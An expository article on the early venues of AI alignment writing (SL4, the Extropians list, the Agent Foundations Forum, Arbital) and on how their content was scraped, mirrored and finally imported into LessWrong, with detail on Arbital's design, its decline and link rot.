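# Moving content from closed AI alignment platforms, mailing lists and wikis

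## Which early alignment sites and mailing lists closed, and what does moving their content involve?

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to pursue the goals their developers intended. From about 2000 to 2017, much of the writing on it appeared on mailing lists, wikis and small web forums, most of which have since closed or fallen out of use. Readers today depend largely on copies, some made by the people who ran the sites and others by volunteers who downloaded the pages. The copies are often incomplete, and later writing still links to the old addresses.

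The main venues, roughly by age, were these:

- The Extropians list (from 1991, according to *The Extropian Creed*) was an e-mail list for technological optimists, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prolific writer on the dangers of AI. Its messages are now in several public archives, which *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* brings together in one browsable site.
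- SL4, or "Shock Level Four" (first e-mail on 6 February 2000), was Yudkowsky's offshoot of the Extropians list for people who wanted to discuss the most startling future technologies, above all superintelligent machines. A copy of the SL4 site stands on the domain of Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote for both lists.
- The first LessWrong wiki (created on 12 March 2009) was the work of readers of LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning that Yudkowsky had started the month before. Its pages are now part of the present LessWrong site, as LessWrong's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* records.
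- The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum (public from 18 March 2015) served researchers working on the mathematical problems set out by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that announced it in MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). Its posts are now on the AI Alignment Forum, a site that the LessWrong team runs.
- Arbital (abandoned in 2017) was an attempt at a successor to Wikipedia, on which Yudkowsky wrote something like a quarter of a million words, mostly about alignment. Its public pages moved to LessWrong in early 2025, as the team there announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*.

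Some of these dates are uncertain. LessWrong's page on its own history says SL4 started "around 2001", but *Timeline of the rationality community*, the source of the SL4 and wiki dates above, dates the first message to February 2000 based on the list's own archive, which is more reliable. The Extropians list still runs, so "closed" is too strong a word for it. Its members set it up again on a new platform after technical trouble.

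### Why the ideas appeared there

When SL4 began, there was hardly an alignment field to submit papers to. MIRI was founded, under another name, only in July 2000. The people who cared about the subject were scattered, many of them were amateurs, and they found one another by e-mail. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir written about twenty years later, describes how its author joined the Extropians list in the late 1990s, probably through a link on the technology news site Slashdot, and then moved to SL4, where a central question was whether a generally intelligent machine would be safe or dangerous by default. The conversation then moved to a chat channel, to Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson started in 2006, and finally to LessWrong. The memoirist is openly unsure who was on which list, but the order of the venues agrees with the dated records.

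By 2015 there was a research programme whose participants still wanted a forum, and MIRI wanted a place for mathematical collaboration that newcomers could find and join directly. *Welcome new contributors*, the post that opened the Agent Foundations Forum to the public, says that many early users came from a closed e-mail group on decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose). They worked on unfinished problems, such as how to build a machine that does not resist correction when its developers have made a mistake, and partial proofs on such problems are easier to post than to publish. In 2018 the team behind the AI Alignment Forum argued similarly that a website could give researchers faster and fuller review than the conference or journal the team might have worked on twenty years earlier.

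Those reasons come from people who were building forums, so they favor forums. MIRI also wrote papers, and the welcome post cited one for each of the six research topics it listed. The forum recorded the arguments made along the way, including objections and failed attempts, which the papers generally left out.

This way of working scattered the record. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows Dai posting to the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, a mailing list about parallel universes from 1998 to 2010, SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and LessWrong from 2009. A reader tracing how one of Dai's ideas developed may need four archives, each with its own web addresses and its own risk of disappearing.

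Later writers consult this material partly for definitions. Arbital had pages on terms that alignment researchers still use, and when the LessWrong team imported them, it recommended nineteen as worth reading now. Arbital's term "context disaster" (a system behaves well in training but badly once deployed) has mostly been replaced by "misgeneralization", so a reader who knows only the new term needs the link to find the old page. The recent *Intro to AI Alignment* states the orthogonality thesis (an agent of any intelligence can have any goal) in two sentences and refers doubtful readers to the LessWrong wiki for the argument.

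The other use is historical. *A double feature on the Extropians*, based on a reading of the old list, describes repeated surprise at how much of the present debate about AI and human extinction was already there in 1996. A claim about who said something first needs a link to the original, dated message rather than a summary.

### What can happen to a page

An invented page shows what different ways of saving a site involve. Suppose that in 2014 a user called Ines wrote "The Patient Gardener" on a small wiki. The page is about an AI that behaves well only while it waits for its chance. Two other users edited it over the following year. Five comments appear below the text, along with a box where readers could enter a probability and see everyone's average. Ines also left an unpublished draft of a second half, and argued about it with one of the editors in private messages. Thirty blog posts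 elsewhere link to the page. The wiki's owner now wants to stop paying for the site.

The fullest copy would be a database export, or dump, which is a complete copy of the site's stored data that only someone with access to the server can make. It would contain the text, the comments, every probability with the name of the reader who entered it, and the page's revision history, which records who changed it, when and how. It would also contain private material such as drafts and quarrels, so an owner may hesitate to hand it over, and somebody has to separate the private material from the public before publishing any of it. The data are tables of text and numbers, so a programmer must write something to display them unless the software that turned them into pages comes too.

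A scrape is a copy made by downloading a site's public pages or data one by one, usually with a program that starts from an index and follows the links. It needs no access to the server. A scrape of Ines's wiki would catch the current text and the visible comments. It would miss the draft and the messages, as well as the earlier versions unless the wiki showed them publicly and the program downloaded them. The probability box would probably be copied as an empty frame. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who has archived web pages for years, explains in *Archiving URLs* that the common download tool wget does not run the small programs inside a page, so whatever those programs would have fetched is missing from the copy.

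Scraping also takes more work than it seems to. Ngo (2021), in *SL4 in more legible format*, asked whether anyone had the SL4 archive in a more readable form, such as a single file, and offered to pay for one. Another user wrote a short program to download every message linked from the list's index, a job too long for one evening. The combined file was 128 mebibytes, and it crashed one browser and made another very slow. One wrong command also left line-break codes as stray characters throughout the text. A second respondent proposed converting the pages back into an mbox, a plain file format that stores e-mails with their original headers and from which anyone can rebuild a list archive.

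The largest scrape is the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of dated copies of web pages. It is the first place to look for a lost page, but Gwern regularly finds dead links that it has no copy of.

Anyone with a copy of a closed site can put it online at a different address, as a mirror. Someone has to pay for the server and domain name, so a mirror can close for the same reason as the original. Its pages also stay as they were when they were copied. On Wei Dai's copy of the SL4 site, the page about the list's chat room still says that a dozen or more people are always there, announces a discussion for 2004, and recommends connecting through a Java applet, which current browsers can't run. A mirror may also lack some of the original's features. Volunteers mirrored Arbital on GreaterWrong, an alternative front end for LessWrong, but users there could not choose between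 versions of a page or see the probabilities that readers had given to claims.

Migration, or import, goes further and moves the content into another site's database, where people can read and edit it in that site's format. "The Patient Gardener" would get the new site's layout and search, and people could comment on it again. The developers need a copy of the content and must decide what to do with every part that has no counterpart on the new site, such as whether to put Ines's name on an account she never opened. They must also decide which text to keep if the new site already has a page on the same idea. When the LessWrong team found such duplicates while importing the old wiki, it placed the old revision history before the new one and asked volunteers to merge the two texts by hand. Arbital's reading paths were imported only in a limited, read-only form. Even a faithful import can leave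 text that no longer fits its surroundings. The Agent Foundations welcome post, now on the Alignment Forum, still contains an apology for the rough edges of software that the forum no longer uses.

None of this fixes the links in the thirty blog posts, which still lead to the old wiki. Those links need redirects, server rules that send visitors from an old address to the new one. Setting these up requires a table that matches each old page with its new address, and control of the old domain for as long as the links are to work. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) promised to import all content from the Agent Foundations Forum and forward all its old addresses. The LessWrong team also planned redirects for Arbital, but first needed Yudkowsky's approval. Gwern calls redirects "broken links in disguise", especially when a site's owner sends every old address to the home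 page. Such a redirect can be worse than none, because neither the reader nor an automatic checker gets an error message.

### Lost, unreachable or unnoticed

Link rot occurs when a link stops leading to any page, usually returning a 404 ("not found") or 410 ("gone") error. Content drift occurs when the page behind a working link changes and no longer shows what the writer cited. *Perma* (2014), a study of links in law journals and court opinions, calls content drift "reference rot", a term other researchers use for both problems together. *SemLink* (2026) calls content drift "semantic drift" and gives examples such as an expired domain filled with advertisements.

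Web pages often change after they are cited. *Scholarly Context Adrift* compared 241,091 web pages cited in scholarly articles with archived copies from around the time of publication, and about three in four had changed, though some of the changes were too small to mislead anyone. Wiki pages are meant to change. LessWrong invites edits to the pages it imported from Arbital, with a stricter standard for the best of them, so a working redirect may take readers from a 2016 link to text that the person who cited the page never saw. An intact revision history lets readers recover the version cited.

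An error message is poor evidence that a page has been destroyed, since a reader sees the same one when the text is safe on another server and only the address has stopped working. Sometimes the data is gone, and no redirect or search tool can recover it. MySpace lost all the music its users uploaded from 2003 to 2015, according to *Archiving URLs*, and an anonymous academic study rescued only some of the music from 2008 to 2010.

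The Extropians mailing list once appeared to have lost its early messages. At first, the list was open only to paying members, who could not forward messages to anyone else. Posts began to appear in a web archive around July 1996, when More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, told subscribers that the list was moving to a new server. Three years later, a member mentioned that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, replied in capital letters with a lament about the burning of the library of Alexandria. Max More (1999), president of the institute behind the list, answered the same day that he had practically all of the messages, back to 1991 or 1992, and believed that at least two other people did as well. Because the messages were only in private hands, outsiders could not tell that they had survived.

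Texts can also be overlooked while they are still online. The maker of the interactive Extropians site began with about 130,000 messages, believing that the list had died out after them. Adrian Tymes, a member from the old days, pointed out that it had continued under a slightly different name, with a separate public archive. Adding those messages brought the collection to 256,000, nearly half of which had been online all along without the maker knowing.

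## What was Arbital, and why was it abandoned?

Arbital was a wiki for explaining difficult ideas. A small company built it between 2015 and 2017, following Yudkowsky's design. Few people wrote for it. Its founder gave up at the end of 2017, and the site stayed online for about seven more years, working less and less well.

Most of what outsiders know about the company comes from that founder, the programmer Alexei Andreev. He posted a short status report, *What's up with Arbital?*, in spring 2017 and a much longer account, *Arbital postmortem*, after giving up. He wrote the postmortem from memory and warns that the dates are fuzzy, since most of the events were at least a year old by then. Yudkowsky and two former colleagues read it before publication, so it is probably right about the main events. The judgments about why things went wrong are Andreev's own, and Yudkowsky disputed one of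 them in the comments.

### The plan

Yudkowsky first pitched the idea to Andreev in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked for earlier attempts to map knowledge in software, found many defunct ones, and said no. In January 2015, short of startup ideas, he changed his mind, reasoning that at worst he would build a tool useful only to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, who was officially only an adviser, supplied the design, and Andreev wrote all the code.

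Yudkowsky thought Wikipedia was good for looking up a city's population but poor for learning anything hard. An encyclopedia has one article per subject, while a high-school student, a programmer and a mathematician need different explanations. He wanted Arbital to hold several explanations of each idea and use software to guide each reader to the right one. If that worked, Arbital would go on to do for arguments what Wikipedia had done for facts, with each dispute happening once, in one place, and a record of who believed what.

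By mid-2015 Andreev understood the plan as solving five problems, roughly in this order: explanations, debate, notifications, ratings and karma (a reputation score for each user). Yudkowsky wrote a 55-page document describing the plan later that year. Andreev also expected the company to make a lot of money, but he later conceded that the steps from the product to income were too indirect.

### How the site worked

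The basic unit was a page about one concept. Andreev (2015), in *Arbital features*, compared the links between pages to the structure of a textbook, in which chapters belong to the book and sections to the chapters. Most of the unusual features dealt with the fact that readers arrive knowing different amounts:

- A lens was an alternative version of a page, shown as a tab. The main page on derivatives might use limits and formal notation, while a lens explained the same thing with tangents and pictures.
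- A summary appeared when a reader hovered over a link, so that the reader could check an unfamiliar term without leaving the page. Authors could write several summaries for one page.
- A requisite was a piece of knowledge that a page required or taught. Readers could mark a page as understood, and the site took this into account when checking whether they were ready for other pages.
- A path was a reading order, which the software could work out from the requisites.
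- A redlink was a link, in red, to a page that nobody had written yet. Authors used it as a placeholder for an idea that still needed explaining.

Arbital also had readers rate a page's quality separately from whether they agreed with it. A like meant that the page did its job well. It moved the page up in search results and earned the author karma. Andreev's example was a long, well-sourced argument that humans are not causing global warming, which he thought deserved a like even from a reader who rejected the conclusion. Readers showed whether they agreed by voting. They gave a probability for a factual proposition, such as "Vitamin D helps prevent cancer", and marked how far they agreed with a proposal. Anyone could hover over a cluster of votes to see who had cast them. A page that put a proposition to a vote was called a claim, and bloggers could reuse a claim in several posts.

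The help page on Arbital paths describes how the software chose a sequence of pages for a reader. If a reader wanted to learn about integrals, the program first dropped anything the reader already knew. It then looked for a page that taught integrals, using a scoring formula that ranked pages with fewer requirements higher, other things being equal. If that page required derivatives, the program looked for a page that taught derivatives, and so on until every requirement was met. Finally, it ordered the pages so that each came after the ones it depended on. If two pages required each other, it chose their order arbitrarily.

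The showpiece was a guide to Bayes' rule, the law of probability that determines how much new evidence should change a belief. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* gives a typical problem. About 20% of patients have a disease, and a test strip turns black for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. Out of 100 patients, 18 sick people and 24 healthy ones will have black strips, so a patient with a black strip has an 18 in 42 chance of being ill, or about 43%.

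The main page on the subject, Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, was a quick summary for people who knew it already, and the guide sat beside it as a tab. It opened with one multiple-choice question. In the copy of Arbital's *Bayes' rule* guide on GreaterWrong, the code behind that question is visible as plain text. Each answer set two switches, one for whether the reader wanted the rule's different forms and one for whether the reader wanted its wider implications. The four combinations led to four routes:

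| What the reader wanted | Different forms | Implications | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A basic understanding | no | no | 3 pages |
| The basics, fast, with algebra | yes | no | 1 page |
| The basics, and why the rule matters | no | yes | 8 pages |
| Everything | yes | yes | 12 pages |

The three-page route started with diagrams of patients like the ones above and ended with the version of the rule that uses odds. The twelve-page route also included pages on the scientific virtues and on why extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Readers could change course with buttons labelled "Say what?" and "Go faster". Arbital's closing page offered a further path about real-world uses, but only to readers who had not taken it, according to their record.

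It is less clear how much of this the software did automatically. *Creating a /learn/ link* (Andreev, 2016) described the guide's routes as generated dynamically from the reader's answers, but in the surviving copy, each of the longer routes is a named path with its pages listed by hand. The team seems to have ended up laying out the routes itself, which fits Andreev's memory of spending too long getting about thirty pages to work together in just the right way.

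Readers saw little of how the software worked. In May 2018, a blogger looking for an introduction to Bayesian statistics found the guide and recommended it in *Back to Basics* (2018) because it asked about prior experience, adjusted the explanation to fit, and made the same point in several ways. Andreev doubted that many people noticed even that much, since readers who had a good experience couldn't see the worse one they had avoided.

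### Who wrote what

Yudkowsky wrote much of Arbital's material on alignment, about a quarter of a million words by the LessWrong team's estimate. In a volunteer copy of the site, the indexes of pages by likes and by editor list his name beside most of the alignment articles. Some cover ideas that are now standard, such as instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means, like acquiring computing power. More specialized articles include "Diamond maximizer", on how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power, and "Mindcrime", on whether a machine intelligence might contain large numbers of unhappy conscious processes.

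Nate Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, wrote an introductory guide to logarithms, several of the Bayes pages and many of the basic entries on abstract algebra. The index also lists Soares as the author of the page on corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it), one of the articles that the LessWrong team later collected as *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*. The index is only a rough guide to authorship, because it gives one name per page and other people could propose edits.

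The index lists a page called "Paul Christiano's AI control blog" and at least three posts by Christiano, another alignment researcher: "Handling errors with arguments", "Modeling AI control with humans" and "Optimization and goals". They look like blog entries rather than wiki articles. One begins by referring to a recent proposal of his, and another begins with what he has lately been trying to build. All three were probably copies of posts he had first published elsewhere, in which case their survival didn't depend on Arbital's. The index doesn't label them as copies, though it does describe "Nate's ruminations", a set of posts by Soares, as a mirror of a blog.

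Volunteers wrote much of the mathematics. Patrick Stevens contributed pages on group theory, Adele Lopez on geometric algebra and Kevin Clancy on order theory. When Arbital later turned to debate, it added claims for readers to vote on. One was that a colony in space would protect humanity from AI about as well as a warm scarf, and another was that "our community" should move out of the United States.

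The LessWrong team thinks the Bayes and logarithm guides are probably among the best mathematics teaching material online. It also thinks the alignment pages had fewer readers than they deserved, perhaps because the platform never took off. The team wrote this while promoting its own import, but readers of the time were also enthusiastic about the Bayes guide.

### From AI to mathematics to debate

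Arbital opened at the end of 2015 as a private trial for MIRI. Andreev hoped that people other than Yudkowsky would start using it, but it took many months before anyone else at MIRI did. A designer who had helped simplify the site before the trial often urged Andreev to drop features. Andreev later agreed that the project had too many parts, many of which hardly anybody used. The question-and-answer system, for example, had no questions in it.

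Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined the company around April 2016. The founders still wanted most to explain AI safety, but they feared that a site about AI safety alone, written mostly by one author, would never win general trust, so they made mathematics the main topic. They invited writers, held a writing party, and set up a chat channel, where Eric Bruylant, who had worked with Wikipedia's volunteers, built a small community.

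At its height, Arbital had about a dozen regular writers, who added a few pages every week, and between 50 and 200 readers a day. Most of those readers came from Yudkowsky's popular older essay, *Bayes' Theorem*, where a notice at the top sent people to the Arbital guide instead. In August 2016, about nine investors put in $300,000, most of them because of Yudkowsky.

Around the same time, the team concluded that things were going badly. Yudkowsky decided which features to build and how, but he was not in the office every day, and the others couldn't predict what he would want next. He often overruled them when they tried something different. He was also the site's only serious user, and so almost the only source of feedback. The three employees chose to start making the decisions themselves and to consult him only occasionally.

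Late in 2016 the Arbital team gave up on mathematics and turned to debate. Anna Salamon, who was advising them, had recently argued that the decline of LessWrong had left its readers without a common place to talk. In December alexei and Eric B (the user names of Andreev and, it seems, Bruylant) proposed Arbital as that place in *Arbital as single conversational locus*. Their best guess was that LessWrong would eventually become an archive, with Arbital as its official replacement. They offered to help move LessWrong's content to Arbital, but eight years later Arbital's content was moved to LessWrong instead.

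In the new design, people would blog on Arbital and make a page for each claim they discussed, and readers would vote on the claims to show where they agreed. The team had rejected the more obvious idea of a tree of arguments, rebuttals and counter-rebuttals, because such trees are hard to read and take a lot of work to maintain. It wanted to support "double crux", a method in which two people who disagree look for the question that would change both their minds, but never did. A page on Arbital invited people to try the prototype by voting on claims and proposing comments, but the team admitted only a few at a time. Nobody had clearly taken over Yudkowsky's role, so the staff debated even small design choices, and progress slowed.

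Early in 2017 Andreev burned out and spent a month playing video games. When he returned, he no longer believed in the plan, but Rogstad and Zolayvar wanted to continue. They left, and Andreev began working alone on "Arbital 2.0", a blogging platform with separate channels for each of a writer's interests. He intended to start with mathematicians, who had few good blogging tools that could display formulas. He wrote to a hundred or more of them, and a good number were enthusiastic. By summer he could hardly bring himself to work on the platform, and by the end of the year he had stopped. He then began to close the company and transfer its software and other intellectual property to MIRI.

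The usual date for Arbital's end, 2017, covers two events. The team broke up at the start of that year, and its successor failed at the end. The original site stayed online after both, and Yudkowsky was still writing alignment pages on it that spring.

### Why so few people wrote for it

Andreev's account is that nearly everyone wanted to read good explanations but hardly anyone wanted to write them. A good explanation of three to five pages might take ten hours to write, so the company could not afford to pay for many. Arbital's format made the work harder, because each page had to make sense by itself and also fit into sequences with other people's pages. When the company turned to debate, Andreev again found that people liked the idea but imagined someone else doing the writing.

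In a comment on the postmortem, one of the people the team had asked to contribute mathematics in 2016 described the problem from a writer's point of view. This person wrote almost compulsively on Math StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, because each question came from a particular person who would say thank you. On Arbital, a writer had to choose a topic, imagine an unknown audience, and rely on earlier pages by strangers.

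Wikipedia is a counterexample, since its volunteers also write for strangers and get little credit. One of the first users of the Czech Wikipedia replied that a committed core of editors writes most of it, motivated by feedback from other editors, standing in the community and some real power. This commenter thought almost nothing in Arbital was designed to provide these. Andreev largely agreed, though he pointed to Bruylant's part-time work on the community.

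Yudkowsky denied overlooking the problem, saying that he had designed incentives for writers from the start and that the team ran out of time before building them. He also said he had never expected any existing version of Arbital to attract many users, and had told the team so. His account is hard to check because he had not published the 55-page document. Habryka, who worked at Arbital after Andreev went on leave, thought that even the document and several long conversations were not enough for someone else to predict which ideas Yudkowsky would reject. If so, the design could not have been finished without far more of Yudkowsky's time.

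Readers of the 2017 status report had a simpler explanation for the lack of contributions, which was that Arbital had kept them out. One had tried to make an account and failed, and another had heard of a waiting list. Visitors could only "propose" a comment for approval, a precaution against trolls that Andreev later called premature. One reader who wanted to respond to an Arbital post did so on Facebook, which had a comment box. Several asked how the team could conclude that people were unwilling to contribute when the site was invitation-only and nobody advertised it. Andreev conceded that the team had probably made a mistake about openness. But he argued that it had approached the people who were most excited about the idea and already spent much of their time writing, so others would have contributed even less.

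That is a fair answer for mathematics, where the team recruited for months and still had only a dozen regulars, but it is weaker for debate, where by Andreev's own account they approached only a few people. The team also never properly tested Arbital's central idea, that software can fit an explanation to the reader. Many people loved the Bayes guide, but the team could not tell whether the reason was the format or Yudkowsky's writing. One commenter suggested that they might have found out with less work by putting the same text on a plain website, with only the reading features, before building tools for writers.

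### The site after 2017

In the status report, Andreev was confident that the platform would not go away, because Yudkowsky relied on its special features and MIRI would probably adopt it if the company failed. The site did stay up, but it was already slow. Its subject indexes could take 30 seconds to load. One visitor with a fast computer described about ten seconds of a nearly blank page, then about ten more in which the browser stopped responding, before any text appeared. Andreev blamed the site's age and the many features the team had added to the code while trying different approaches. Google's ready-made interface components had also turned out to be too heavy.

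Arbital's Bayes guide still worked for a blogger who found it in May 2018, but some later readers chose a path in it and met a broken link. A volunteer found the site "unusably slow and hard to search" and copied all of it for *Arbital Scrape*. *Arbital Scrape V2* gives the same reason. At some point before the LessWrong team stepped in, the search function broke altogether, and restrictions on Google App Engine, which hosted the site, made it very hard to repair. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* reports that by early 2025 nobody could register or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all.

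Because people could no longer log in, they could not edit pages, like them or vote on claims, so a site designed for continuous revision had become a fixed set of texts. Readers who had a page's exact address could still open it, though it loaded slowly. Without the address, a page was hard to find, because search did not work and the indexes had been very slow even in 2017.

Outsiders could do little about the software. In 2017, Andreev declined to publish the code because he was building a business on something similar. When he closed the company, he said only that MIRI would probably release it. The text was under a Creative Commons licence, so anyone could copy and republish it.

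## What did volunteers save from Arbital while it was failing?

In June 2019 a LessWrong user copied Arbital's public pages and put them online as plain web pages. Two mirrors followed within the month. These copies gave readers fast access to the articles until LessWrong took them over in 2025, but links to Arbital still led to the original site instead of the copies.

### Two scrapes in June 2019

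Patrick Stevens, who had written many of Arbital's group theory pages, asked for a database export in about 2018 and was told it was too difficult. He described this in a comment on *Arbital Scrape*, the post in which a user called emmab announced a scraped copy of the site. Emmab's GitHub account is in the name of Emma Borhanian, and GreaterWrong's archive of LessWrong posts dates the announcement to 6 June 2019.

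Borhanian had found the site too slow to use. The copy consisted of ordinary web pages that anyone could download and read offline. The only program the pages needed was MathJax, which displays mathematical formulas in a browser. Borhanian put the files on Google Drive and a browsable version on GitHub's web hosting service.

The first version had gaps. A reader who remembered Yudkowsky's introductory dialogue on Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of predicting sequences with unlimited computing power, went looking for it and found it missing. Its original address was also returning an error. That address suggests why the program missed it. The dialogue was a lens, with its own code, that opened as a tab on another page, so a program that listed only main pages would have skipped it. Relying on readers to remember missing pages is a haphazard way to check a copy of a large site.

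The second version came out on 25 June, according to GreaterWrong. emmab listed the changes: better display of mathematics and formatting of links, links between the copied pages, pages missing from the first version, and the source code of the copying program. A few interactive demonstrations also worked. Borhanian added a second download site, MEGA, so the files no longer depended on Google alone.

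The program first downloaded a record of each page in JSON, a text format for structured data, and then built the readable pages from those records, so Borhanian could fix the formulas or the links without putting more load on Arbital's struggling server. To stop other people from repeating the download, Borhanian disabled the first stage with one line of code and initially kept the program off GitHub, supplying it only inside the downloadable archive. The program went on GitHub once Borhanian learned which licence covered Arbital's text.

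In the comments on the first post, someone else reported building a similar copy that would be ready soon, and Borhanian offered to wait and see which was better. Another commenter asked what Arbital was. A third had looked through Borhanian's copy and found a lot of good material they had never known about. The post now opens with a pointer to *Arbital Scrape V2*.

### The two mirrors

The mirror at obormot.net was online before the second scrape, and its operator replaced the files when the new version appeared. The operator was probably Said Achmiz, since one commenter remembered that "Said" had wanted to host a static version of the site. A static site consists of finished pages with no database behind them, so it loads quickly and needs little maintenance, but visitors can't edit pages or vote.

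Borhanian's records made new ways of browsing possible. The obormot.net copy of Arbital has one index arranged by the people who liked each page, and another arranged by editor. These were useful substitutes for Arbital's own slow subject indexes. (The first also gathers each person's likes in one place, which raises a question of privacy.)

The previews in these indexes show where the conversion failed. The entry for "Mic-Ra-finance and the illusion of control" introduces a list of the claims the post discusses, then gives three items like "[claim([6th])]" where Arbital readers would have seen claims to vote on. Other previews contain link brackets with no address inside. A page about Arbital's plans for discussion has a stray pair of percent signs, which Arbital used to mark the end of a special block of text such as a note.

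The second mirror was part of GreaterWrong, the alternative front end for LessWrong. According to Bloom in *GreaterWrong Meta*, Achmiz and a user called clone of saturn maintain it independently of the LessWrong team. Clone of saturn announced the Arbital viewer on 28 June 2019, three days after the second scrape, according to GreaterWrong's archive. GreaterWrong requests current LessWrong data from the main site, but it apparently used Borhanian's stored copy for Arbital, since a commenter wrote on launch day that the missing dialogue was in the new scrape and could be read on GreaterWrong. If so, the viewer did not need Arbital's server.

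GreaterWrong describes its focus as "speed and usability". It offers nine visual themes, adjustable text width, keyboard navigation and automatic tables of contents. In the comments on *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the LessWrong team's 2025 announcement, a reader pointed out that GreaterWrong's Arbital mirror had been there for years and did not have the original's loading problems. Someone replied that the mirror had been a very good resource for linking to but lacked "quite a large fraction" of Arbital's features. The missing features included the choice of lenses, the probabilities on claims, and many small parts of the interface that had taken the LessWrong team a lot of work to import.

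The scrape may still contain some of what the mirrors did not show, because each downloaded record has fields for lenses and votes.

### What one record contains

A good example is the record for the page that introduced the site to visitors, written mainly by Andreev (2015), in *Arbital*. Its main fields are these:

| What it records | Field | Value for the page "Arbital" |
|---|---|---|
| The article | `text` | 5,201 characters, including formatting codes |
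| Who created the page, and when | `pageCreatorId`, `pageCreatedAt` | Alexei Andreev, 30 March 2015 |
| The current version | `edit`, `editCreatedAt` | Number 33, 8 August 2016 |
| Contributors | `creatorIds` | Eight people |
| Pages above it | `parentIds` | None |
| Pages below it | `childIds` | 13 |
| Comments | `commentIds` | Two codes, without the comments themselves |
| Views | `viewCount` | 2,591 |
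| Likes | `individualLikes` | 24 user names and one bare number |
| Changes | `changeLogs` | Dated entries with user names, 2015 to 2019 |
| Earlier versions | `editHistory` | Empty |

The article field contains formatting codes that affect its meaning, so it is less readable than it sounds. In the first sentence, Arbital offers explanations for "everything", with that word crossed out and "math" after it. A copy without the codes would read "everything math".

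More was lost from the links. Arbital stored a link to another of its pages as a short code, sometimes followed by the words to display. The link to the Bayes guide is "1zq" plus a phrase, so a reader who sees only the stored text can still guess where it went. But the summary also invites people who want to help to look at "[4d6]", which has only the code because Arbital's software would have filled in the page's title. Another sentence says how easy it should be to get a reminder of what a "[-3rb]" is, and without the software a reader can't tell which mathematical term Andreev meant.

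Turning these codes back into links requires a table that matches each code with a page. Borhanian could build one because the scrape had a record for every page it reached. The file for this page is called "3d", which was evidently the page's code, while the record built from it uses the name "Arbital". Someone who had saved only the text of a few favorite articles would have had no such table and would have lost most of the links between them.

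The list of contributors can also mislead, because it mixes people who wrote the article with at least one person whose proposed edits never went live. Anton Chaynikov proposed two edits within about a minute of each other on 23 September 2019, but the current version is still the one from 2016. The record shows no reply to him.

Those two proposals came three months after the second scrape, so Borhanian must have downloaded at least this page again later. A reader who cites the copy as "the June 2019 scrape" may be citing a newer version.

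### What a copy from outside could not reach

The record contains only what Arbital's server sent to outsiders, including notices about what they could not do, such as edit the page or comment without being a member. It does not include anything that required membership or special permission to view.

The largest such area may have been the private domains. Andreev explains in *Arbital postmortem* that a group could effectively have its own private Arbital at a separate address. A scrape of public pages would miss these entirely, and outsiders can't tell how much they contained.

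Unpublished drafts were also missing. The current version of the "Arbital" page is number 33 and Chaynikov's proposals are numbers 35 and 36, but the log has no number 34. Number 34 may have been a draft that somebody saved and never published, though a gap in the numbering is weak evidence of that.

The log for 8 June 2016 has a clearer trace of a missing page. Yudkowsky attached a page with the code "43m" below this one that day. The log does not record anyone detaching it, but it is absent from the list of 13 child pages, and Borhanian's program did not replace its code with a name, as it did for the pages on that list. The most likely explanation is that somebody deleted the page or closed it to the public. The surviving record shows who attached it and the exact minute, but does not include its title or any of its text.

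The record also preserves little of the earlier versions. The log lists edits by Anna Salamon on 8 April 2015 and Nate Soares on 6 July 2016, but not what either changed. Bruylant left notes on two edits, and one note reads "reworded, explaining briefly why being a closed platform is bad". Most of the other edits are recorded only as a name and a time. The server may have supplied the old texts on a separate request, but this record doesn't contain them. A historian can therefore see how often people revised an Arbital article, but usually not how its argument changed.

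Arbital's software for choosing reading paths, searching and counting votes ran on its server. A scrape can copy a result that the server sends out, such as a total of 25 likes, but not the code that produced it.

### Readable, but at a different address

How much this matters depends on what the features were worth. One commenter on the first scrape thought they had never added more than about 30% to the value the text would have had on an ordinary site. That figure is a guess, but it seems about right for the alignment articles, which are mostly essays that can be read from top to bottom. It is less convincing for the Bayes guide, which has four routes through it.

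The volunteers saved most of what readers wanted from the essays, about five and a half years before the official import. By the end of June 2019 there were copies on Google Drive, MEGA, GitHub and two independently run mirrors, and anyone could keep another on a laptop. The public articles would therefore have survived even if Arbital's server had failed completely that summer.

The volunteers could do much less about links. Each article now had at least four public addresses: the original, Borhanian's copy and the two mirrors. A writer citing an article had to choose between the official address, which loaded badly, and a volunteer's address, which might not last. Older links still led to Arbital itself, and readers who followed them had to know about the mirrors to look there.

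Each of Borhanian's records lists a page's original address and its address in the copy. That is enough information to redirect the old addresses to the copy, but the volunteers could not set up the redirects because they did not control Arbital's domain.

People also kept linking to the original Arbital site out of habit. A later post by Borhanian, listed on LessWrong and dating from 2020 or after, links there when recommending an article by Yudkowsky on how to keep an AI's design far from any that could produce outcomes worse than death.

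## How was Arbital's content moved to LessWrong in 2025, and what changed on the way?

On 20 February 2025 the LessWrong team announced that it had copied Arbital's public pages into LessWrong's database. The copies kept authors' names, dates and comments, and at least one major article also kept its earlier versions. The team rebuilt several of Arbital's features for new pages and kept others only as fixed information on the old ones. It left the forwarding of arbital.com addresses for later.

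### From a failing site to a new database

Oliver Habryka, a LessWrong team member who had once worked at Arbital, was considering an import while Arbital's search was broken. He said so in a comment that Gwern reprints in *Proposal*, an exchange between the two about combining forums with wikis. Besides rescuing the articles, Habryka wanted more writing like the essays on Gwern's site, which Gwern keeps revising and other people cite as stable references. LessWrong posts, by contrast, are tied to the date they were published. LessWrong had a wiki, but it was used mainly to label posts by subject, and readers had no good way to come across a page that one person had written. Habryka thought importing Arbital might be a natural time to change this.

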